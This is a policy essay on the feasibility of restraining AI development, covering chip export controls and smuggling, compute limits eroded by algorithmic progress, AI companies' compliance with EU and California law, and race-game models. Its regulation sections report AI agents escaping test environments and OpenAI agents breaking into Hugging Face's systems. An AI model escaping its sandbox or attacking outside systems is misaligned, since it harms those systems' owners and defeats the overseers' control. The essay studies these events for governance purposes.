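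Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but do not manufacture them. A factory, or fab, builds the chips in layers on a disc of silicon. A lithography machine prints each layer's pattern with light. The smallest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that print with it. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's leading AI chips. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Other manufacturers then assemble the parts into servers, which they sell to data centres.

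Each of the early stages is a chokepoint, because a rule on one or two companies affects everyone who buys from them. These companies are easy to find and have a lot to lose. A country without their products can't replace them quickly. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that new ways of manufacturing chips have historically taken decades to mature.

Chips get harder to control as they move down the supply chain. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that computers containing his company's chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Barnett thinks it would be considerably easier to track new chips from the factory than to find chips already sold. Most AI computing power still sits in a fairly small number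 of large data centres. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so governments that want to track it all have more to find every month.

### American rules and reversals

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips and some of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits. A year later the department replaced its limit on how fast chips exchange data with one on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power per unit of area. It also restricted more manufacturing equipment, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch rules. Because China had been buying through intermediaries, the department required licences for exports to 43 countries (Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*).

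Policy became less consistent in 2025. That January the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere, with exceptions for close allies and a cap for many other countries, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May without enforcing it. In April it had restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China under the earlier limits. It lifted the restriction in July, and in August it announced that Nvidia could sell chips to China if the government received 15% of the revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025).

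In December 2025 President Trump also agreed to sales of the H200, a more powerful chip, in exchange for a 25% fee. The Commerce Department put this into effect in January 2026 by reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). It later sold $2.4 billion worth of chips from the same generation in one quarter, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

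Until the rule of 16 November 2026, Chinese companies were free to rent chips that they could not legally import. The rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. A data centre that already has the chips also needs permission to start renting them out in this way, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters now also need licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

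The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them would need about seven months to do the calculations that trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. So the rule would slow a Chinese developer that depended on rented chips, but would not stop it from training fairly strong models.

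The US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may also be open to challenge in court. The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for a law letting it regulate the practice (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling, using two methods. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one H100 chip.

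The first method starts with the smuggling alleged in indictments and press investigations, which totals the equivalent of about 282,000 H100 chips in 2024 and 2025. Two cases account for roughly 250,000 of these. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increases it to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed. It guesses that investigators and journalists have noticed about 25% of all smuggling, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar. But it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and a 10% rate would mean eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate.

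The second method estimates sales within China, where selling the banned chips is legal and traders advertise them openly. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of traders (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI combines them into an estimate of 660,000.

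| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 17,000–772,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | Up to late 2026 | 1.5 gigawatts of hardware | None given |

The first three estimates agree partly because they share material. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, produced the first. ChinaTalk built on it, and Epoch AI borrowed from it for its second method. The CNAS analysts found 132 advertisements for banned chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but they called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

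The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much higher figure of 1.5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* calculates that this could mean 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, depending on the model, but SemiAnalysis has not published its own chip count. Customs records are better evidence of large-scale smuggling because they do not depend on traders' claims. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*).

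Prosecutors have started to bring cases against the largest operations. In March 2026 the United States charged a co-founder of the server manufacturer Supermicro and two other people over the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million went on to China within two months in 2025. In Taiwan, the authorities accuse nine people of illegally exporting 130 servers, of which 74 reached China.

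Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though it had stopped selling to the company after some of its inspections were blocked. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations.

The controls have made chips more expensive for Chinese buyers. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A company with billions of dollars to spend can afford that premium. It is also small compared with the premium on illegal pistols in Chicago, where young people paid several times the legal price.

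### Did the controls work?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that the restrictions on chip exports had not slowed China's progress in AI. Nvidia stood to earn billions if they were lifted, but some evidence supported his claim, since Chinese models were only months behind American ones.

Many of those models, however, were trained on Nvidia chips. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) reports that President Trump's adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 models and found signs that they were trained on Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell those chips to China. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*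 adds that this does not prove anyone broke the law, because the chips could have been in a rented data centre abroad. Some developers also had stockpiles. High-Flyer, the investment fund that created DeepSeek, already owned 1,000 AI chips in 2019 (CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*).

People can therefore read the same record in opposite ways. Chinese developers got round the chip controls, as the futility argument predicts, but they would hardly have paid smugglers or rented chips in Thailand if China could make equally good ones. Only two of the 22 notable models that China had developed on its own by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Huawei, the leading Chinese manufacturer, aimed to make 400,000 AI chips in 2025, but Epoch AI judged that these would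 not be enough for frontier training, because many were defective and Huawei had to divide them among many developers.

The controls on manufacturing equipment therefore seem to have worked much better than the controls on finished chips. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), Gregory Allen, a technology analyst who previously worked at the US Defense Department, says that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips have reached China, some of them at military research organisations, but that restrictions on equipment make it difficult for China to produce its own. Chips are small, and companies ship them by the hundred thousand. ASML sells far fewer lithography machines, which are enormous and need its engineers to keep them running.

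A more worrying objection is that the controls backfire by giving China a reason to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on American suppliers. Chinese companies worked harder on their own chips after 2022, and Huawei now says its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. American officials allowed H200 sales partly because they hoped to slow this effort (Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). But China restricted imports of the H20 after the United States had allowed them again, and was reportedly reluctant to buy the H200 too. The Chinese government evidently wants its own chip industry whether or not Nvidia is allowed to sell there. The controls may have made it more determined, but lifting them wouldn't make China depend on American chips again.

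Nobody knows how much the controls slowed China, because nobody can observe what its developers would have done with unlimited chips. The controls were also never complete. Before April 2025 China legally imported H20 chips equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, and until November 2026 it could rent almost any chip. Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that under a policy stricter than any tried so far, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026.

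Whether this amount of smuggling matters depends on the purpose of the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is about a third of China's computing power but only 3% of the world's. A country that wants to stay ahead of its rival can tolerate that much smuggling, but it would undermine a ban on dangerous training. In 100 days, 660,000 H100s working together could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations, more than four times what Epoch AI thinks xAI used to train Grok 4. Smugglers scattered these chips among many buyers, but fewer than 1% of the chips would have been enough to train GPT-4.

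A ban that China supported would be easier to enforce, though, because Chinese police could arrest the traders who now openly advertise banned chips.

### How governments could lose control

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks what could make it impossible for governments to restrain AI later, even if they all wanted to. He imagines a system in which governments ban training above a compute threshold, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track every new chip and restrict research that would weaken the limit. He lists 15 developments that could undermine this system and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

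| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Developers defeat the monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | |
| Training limits | | Developers train on scattered chips, or restrictions on research fail | Better algorithms, or new kinds of AI that need much less training compute |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can survive without human help |
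| Politics | AI companies gain influence, states refuse inspections, or nobody punishes violators | Society comes to depend on AI, or power shifts among states | |

These ratings are Barnett's own judgements, but they fit the history of other technologies. Everything he rates as almost impossible to reverse involves knowledge or software, which people can copy without limit, as they did with encryption programs in the 1990s. Chips, by contrast, wear out and use a lot of electricity, and governments can sometimes find and remove them.

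Training spread across many sites would be especially difficult for governments, because developers could hide at small sites, as bitcoin miners in China did. Training this way is not yet easy, but researchers at AI companies and elsewhere are publishing methods that need less communication between chips. Governments could respond by lowering the number of chips that people may own without monitoring, or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett accepts that a lower limit would be more intrusive and that skilled opponents might evade the traffic checks.

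He thinks governments should act early, because nobody can identify the point at which it becomes too late. This argument is a weak guide to timing, since it would have applied just as well five years ago and will again in five years if nothing has gone wrong. But most of his proposals cost fairly little and do not restrict AI itself. He wants manufacturers to build chips that report their location, and exporters to keep chip-making equipment out of countries that would reject inspections.

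Barnett also wants small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. A government trying to enforce a limit on training would much prefer rented chips to smuggled ones, because a data centre can check who its customers are and cut them off. American officials did, however, treat rented chips as a loophole when Chinese companies used them.

### How better methods weaken a compute limit

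Algorithmic progress weakens a compute threshold each year, even if everyone obeys it. If a capability needs C operations today, the limit is L, and the compute required falls by a factor of r each year, the capability comes within the limit after

t = log(C/L) / log(r) years.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, including Barnett, 2025) proposes a limit of 10²⁴ operations. The draft agreement would also ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored data centres. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s can perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. The table shows how long these limits would keep out of reach a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today.

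| Yearly fall in compute needed | Within the limit of 10²⁴ | Within a year's work for 16 unmonitored chips | Within a year's work for one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 5.6 years | 8.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |

The rates of 3 and 60 are the ends of the range Barnett gives, citing Ho and colleagues (2024), Ho (2026) and Scher (2025). The rate of 6 is only an intermediate value to show how much the result depends on the rate.

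Comparing individual models doesn't settle which rate is right. Kimi K2.5's apparent tenfold saving over GPT-5 within six months would imply a fall of over 100 times a year, but Moonshot may have achieved it partly by distillation, which requires other models to have been trained first. The table's figures also depend on the rate staying constant and on methods discovered on large groups of chips working equally well on small ones, neither of which is certain.

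Governments could keep lowering the limit, but this soon becomes impractical. At the slowest rate, they would have to divide it by 243 over five years, to about 4 × 10²¹ operations. Scher and colleagues would currently let anyone train a model of that size without asking permission. A lower limit would also not prevent training on groups of chips too small to monitor. For these reasons, their draft restricts some research as well as compute, and Barnett thinks governments would need such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

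Restrictions on research are harder to enforce than restrictions on chips, because developing an idea doesn't require a factory, but they may be effective without stopping every researcher. Jeffrey Heninger argues in an essay for AI Impacts that algorithmic progress would slow dramatically during a long pause, because investors and talented people would move to other industries. Nuclear power plants built today still use types of reactor developed before 1970. If the yearly improvement in algorithms fell from 3 times to 1.5 times (an illustration, not a forecast), the capability in the table would take over 11 years to come within the limit instead of about four.

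Heninger uses this argument against the fear that a lasting ban would require a worldwide police state once anyone could build a dangerous AI on a home computer. He says research rarely moves to countries that defy international rules, because it also needs investors, skilled colleagues and a prospect of profit. Most of his examples are pauses of about 50 years, and he accepts there is much less evidence about longer ones.

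The comparison with nuclear power has a weakness. Orders for new reactors nearly stopped in many countries, so there was little profit in designing better ones. But the proposals from Barnett and from Scher and colleagues would both let companies keep running existing AI models, so they would still profit from making them cheaper to run. Some of the methods they found might also make training cheaper. Heninger also assumes that progress depends on people, who can change careers. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective if AI systems learn to do the research themselves.

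## Do AI companies obey the rules they already face?

Export controls don't restrain the large American developers, which already have the chips to train frontier models. Governments that want to restrain them need laws on AI itself, and several such laws took effect in 2025 and 2026. Most of these laws let companies build what they like, but require them to test their models, publish documents and report accidents.

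### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2025 to developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. They must keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also look for dangerous abilities, protect the models from attack and report serious incidents, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

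For the first year, the European Commission could not punish anyone, and many companies neglected their duty to describe their training data. Leading commercial developers gave only broad descriptions, while Hugging Face published detailed ones (Digital Watch, *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*). On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

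Later that month the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, more than 30 companies received one because they had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance. A group that large suggests that many developers had waited to see whether anyone would enforce the rule, though some may have had an excuse, since models released before August 2025 have a grace period. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the regulator had been "very cooperative" until then.

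Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents in which their agents escaped from tests, and that companies had answered the first round of questions. But the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and still did not know how many there had been or which had affected Europe. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Even a company that wants to obey may therefore fail to report some incidents.

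It is also unclear whether these incidents fall under the Act. Some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market, and the escaped agents were still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission would soon open formal proceedings against both companies. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information.

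### California's safety law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Each penalty is therefore less than 0.2% of the company's annual revenue. By comparison, a company with revenue of $20 billion could face a European fine of $600 million.

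Because of a gap in California's SB 53, the law did not require OpenAI to tell the state when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, a few days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

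In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI was treating as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI had not put in place the extra safeguards that its published framework required for such a model. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for departing from its own framework. OpenAI denied any breach. It said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and acknowledged that its wording was ambiguous. The allegation remains unproven, but it points to a weakness in the law, which gives companies a reason to write their frameworks loosely because they will be judged by them.

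The state's main case against OpenAI relies on older laws. On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It also says the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

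OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman said the suit singles out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the case, and the 80 incidents are not 80 confirmed attacks (International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

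Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI would hardly notice. But the court might count many more, such as one for each customer it found OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, which could cost far more.

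The alleged refusal to hand over information is more serious for SB 53 than a late report would be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while officials check what they claim. If companies can withhold the evidence, officials have to take those claims on trust.

### When a rule removes a product

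Companies have quickly withdrawn products when the government that controls the market told them to. China's rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents before the deadline. Both companies earn most of their revenue in China, so neither could risk defying Beijing over a feature. They might resist more, or get more sympathy from officials, if a rule threatened the frontier models that the Chinese government wants them to build.

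OpenAI also obeyed an order from Italy's data-protection authority, issued at the end of March 2023, to stop processing Italians' data. It blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately, though many users there got around the block. It restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied what those users did. They tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared the change in Italy with the change in other European countries. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. They also compared Italy with a weighted average of other countries that resembled it before the ban. Google searches and traffic on Tor,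 a network that hides where its users are, suggested that Italians made significantly more use of tools for getting round internet blocks than this comparison group did.

The fall in output is hard to take at face value, because ChatGPT was four months old and half of all Italian programming probably didn't depend on it yet. A later paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data on over 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The rise in circumvention is more plausible, because ChatGPT was still running elsewhere and people could reach it with a VPN.

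Both papers are about users, not developers. An Italian programmer could reach a working service abroad within minutes, but that isn't evidence about whether OpenAI would have secretly trained a model that a government had forbidden. OpenAI complied with the order it received.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about such apps on their services. Small, obscure developers can supply these systems, so, as with New York's short-term rentals, questioning a few intermediaries is much easier than finding every seller. Software already on a user's own computer will be much harder to reach.

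### Two cases of defiance

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total and ordered it to stop. Clearview answered that it had no office or customers in the EU, so European privacy law didn't apply to it. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it had complied. The Dutch regulator, which had also seen no change in Clearview's behaviour, said it was looking into holding the directors personally responsible.

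Clearview was more careful in the United States, where a court could have enforced a judgment against it. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies anywhere in the country. European regulators had nothing of Clearview's to seize, but defying them has still kept the company out of a large market, because European police who used its tool would be breaking the law. Frontier developers would find it harder than Clearview to ignore European regulators, because they have offices and many paying customers in Europe.

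Anthropic's use of pirated books better shows how a company can profit from breaking the rules first. It downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries while building its early models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was lawful, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library of pirated copies. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files.

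Anthropic's settlement was a record for a copyright case, and it might have been much larger, because American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. But investors had just valued the company at $183 billion, so the settlement cost it less than 1% of that. Anthropic also kept its models. It had meanwhile begun buying and scanning printed books, which the judge found lawful, so it could have obeyed the law from the start, though more slowly and at greater expense. Other developers have learned that piracy can cost a billion dollars, but also that a successful company can afford to pay.

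### Changing the rule instead of breaking it

AI companies have had more success in weakening rules before they take effect than in defying them afterwards. California's first attempt at a safety law, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its replacement, SB 53, left out a section on third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weaker law to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom, however, said he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

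OpenAI had opposed California's efforts, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked the state to strengthen SB 53. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach other organisations' systems (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This would cover the Hugging Face case, which the law had missed. The company may have changed its mind about the danger, or it may prefer a rule that also binds its competitors.

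Governments can also delay a rule. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. Lawmakers postponed most of them to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028, so an employer that hasn't assessed its software yet is not breaking the law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is still asking for comments on the form that some users of these systems will have to fill in.

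Companies can also challenge rules in court. In December 2025, days before a California law on disclosing training data took effect, xAI sued to block it, arguing that the law would destroy trade secrets (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)).

When companies get a law delayed or weakened, the public is no better protected than if they had disobeyed it, but this is poor evidence for the futility argument. A company that expected to ignore a law would have little reason to pay lobbyists and lawyers to change it. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, said that opposition shows a bill is "actually doing something." The difficulty is political, as it was with Uber, and legislators can overcome it if voters care enough.

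Voluntary agreements avoid the fight over legislation, but nobody can enforce them directly. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. Forbes and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Signatories that break it face no legal penalty. A review by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, found that four leading developers had already weakened or abandoned voluntary pledges to pause under certain conditions, according to KQED.

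A voluntary promise can still have some legal force. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models is optional, but companies that sign it use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties, so ignoring it would invite an investigation. In his lawsuit, Bonta argues that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive statements to customers. If he wins, companies will have to be more careful about what they promise, though they could respond by promising less.

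### How much the rules demanded

Most of the laws that companies have obeyed so far were easy to obey. Law professor Salib (2025) defended SB 1047 and New York's similar RAISE Act in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, partly because neither would require any particular safeguard. Companies would choose their own from thousands of possibilities. That makes such laws easier to pass, but it also makes complying with them weak evidence that companies would accept a limit they disliked.

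Outsiders also can't tell how well companies comply with the harder duties. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three European organisations complain that the most demanding parts of the AI Act depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to independently check claims about computing power and test results. Without such checks, a regulator learns only of violations that companies admit, employees reveal or victims discover. Hugging Face noticed the July attack because its own systems were attacked, but if OpenAI had skipped a safety test, there would have been no such victim to notice.

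Even this limited record shows that AI companies sometimes obey the law. They withdrew products when Italy and China required it, and reported at least some accidents to the EU. They were slow to publish information about training data when nobody was enforcing the requirement. Clearview ignored fines from authorities that couldn't enforce them, but settled in the United States, where a court could enforce a ruling against it.

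None of these rules has yet forced a leading developer to abandon a frontier model. The Italian order came closest, and under it OpenAI lost one national market for four weeks. A ban on training the next model might cost a company most of its expected profits, so the company would be under more pressure to hide a violation. Current fines were not designed to counter that much pressure. A company might willingly pay even the European maximum of 3% of turnover for a model that put it ahead of every competitor, unless the Commission also used its power to keep the model off the market.

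## Does holding back hand the lead to someone else?

A company that abandons a frontier model may see a rival build it instead. Some opponents of restraint therefore think it is worse than futile. They expect careful companies and democratic governments to hold back while reckless companies and dictatorships carry on and take the lead. This is a perversity argument in Hirschman's sense, because it accepts that restraint makes an important difference to who builds the technology.

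Grace summarises several such objections from the blogger Scott Alexander. He feared that campaigns for slower progress would mostly slow the United States, and that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies. Whoever carried on would then determine whether the world survived and whose values shaped its future. He doubted that the whole world could agree to slow down, because some countries are, in Grace's paraphrase, "large, scary, and hard to talk to". He also thought that campaigners would lose the goodwill of AI researchers, which they need to get laboratories to take safety seriously.

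In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) argues that even a worldwide pause would do harm, because the global institutions needed to enforce it might lead to permanent tyranny. Belrose also predicts that a pause would stall alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Without new evidence to correct them, researchers would come to accept plausible but false theories.

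Dario Amodei of Anthropic now favours a slowdown, but he too thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He compares trying to learn from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models give researchers plenty to study. If so, Belrose's worry about research is weaker now, as long as a pause on new models lets people keep working on existing ones.

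### When is it best to race?

Grace tests the claim that a country must keep going because its rival will, using a game in which two players, A and B, each decide whether to build a weapon. Building costs 1 unit. If only one player builds, it takes everything the other has, which is worth 10 units. Grace then adds a chance that building destroys everything both players own, as AI might. The table shows what A gains or loses. B's results are the same with the roles swapped.

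| A's choice | B's choice | No risk of disaster | 50% risk | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Hold back | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Hold back | Build | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Build | Build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

With no risk of disaster, A should build whether or not B does. Building gets A 9 rather than 0 if B holds back, and −1 rather than −10 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had. If disaster is certain, A should hold back even if B builds. At a 50% risk, A should do the same as B. Two players who trust each other can then both hold back, but a player who expects the other to build will build too.

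More generally, if p is the probability of disaster, A gets 9 − 20p by building alone, so building is worthwhile only if p is below 45%. If B is building anyway, A gets −1 − 10p by building and −10 by holding back, so A does better by building if p is below 90%.

Grace admits that her numbers are made up, and the answer depends heavily on them. In her game, extinction is no worse than losing everything to a rival, and a second builder adds no danger, as if both used the same flawed method. The next table changes these assumptions. A loss of 100 makes a disaster ten times as bad as defeat. Where a second builder adds danger, each builder has a separate chance p of causing the disaster.

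| Loss in a disaster | Does a second builder add danger? | If B holds back, A should build when | If B builds, A should build when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | p is below 45% | p is below 90% |
| 10 | Yes | p is below 45% | p is below 68% |
| 100 | No | p is below 8% | p is below 90% |
| 100 | Yes | p is below 8% | p is below 9% |

According to Grace, the median AI researcher surveyed puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 5–10%. With her original numbers, anyone who believes this should build regardless of what the rival does. With the numbers in the bottom row, the same person is on the borderline of never building. The third row shows why the belief that a rival will go ahead regardless is such a strong reason to build. If A can neither prevent the disaster nor make it more likely, A has no reason to consider how bad it would be.

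Grace also built a model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, AI built without safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into speed. Putting everything into safety is still the best choice in the model, even though a player who does so has no chance of finishing first. This is because the safety work also makes the rival's AI safer, though it is half as useful to the rival as to the player who does it. Grace doesn't think her models are very good, and this result depends on a reckless rival using someone else's safety methods.

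### Does it matter who wins?

A and B are equally dangerous in Grace's simple game, but people who make the perversity argument usually think a careful developer is much safer than a reckless one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". He calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Suppose a careful company has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a reckless one 20%. If the careful company withdraws and the reckless one takes its place, the chance of disaster is ten times as great.

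Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believe that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent AI. If they are right, the two figures might be more like 90% and 95%, and it would hardly matter who won. Most of the disagreement about racing is therefore over how much a developer's care reduces the risk. No one has built a superintelligent AI, so there is no record to settle it.

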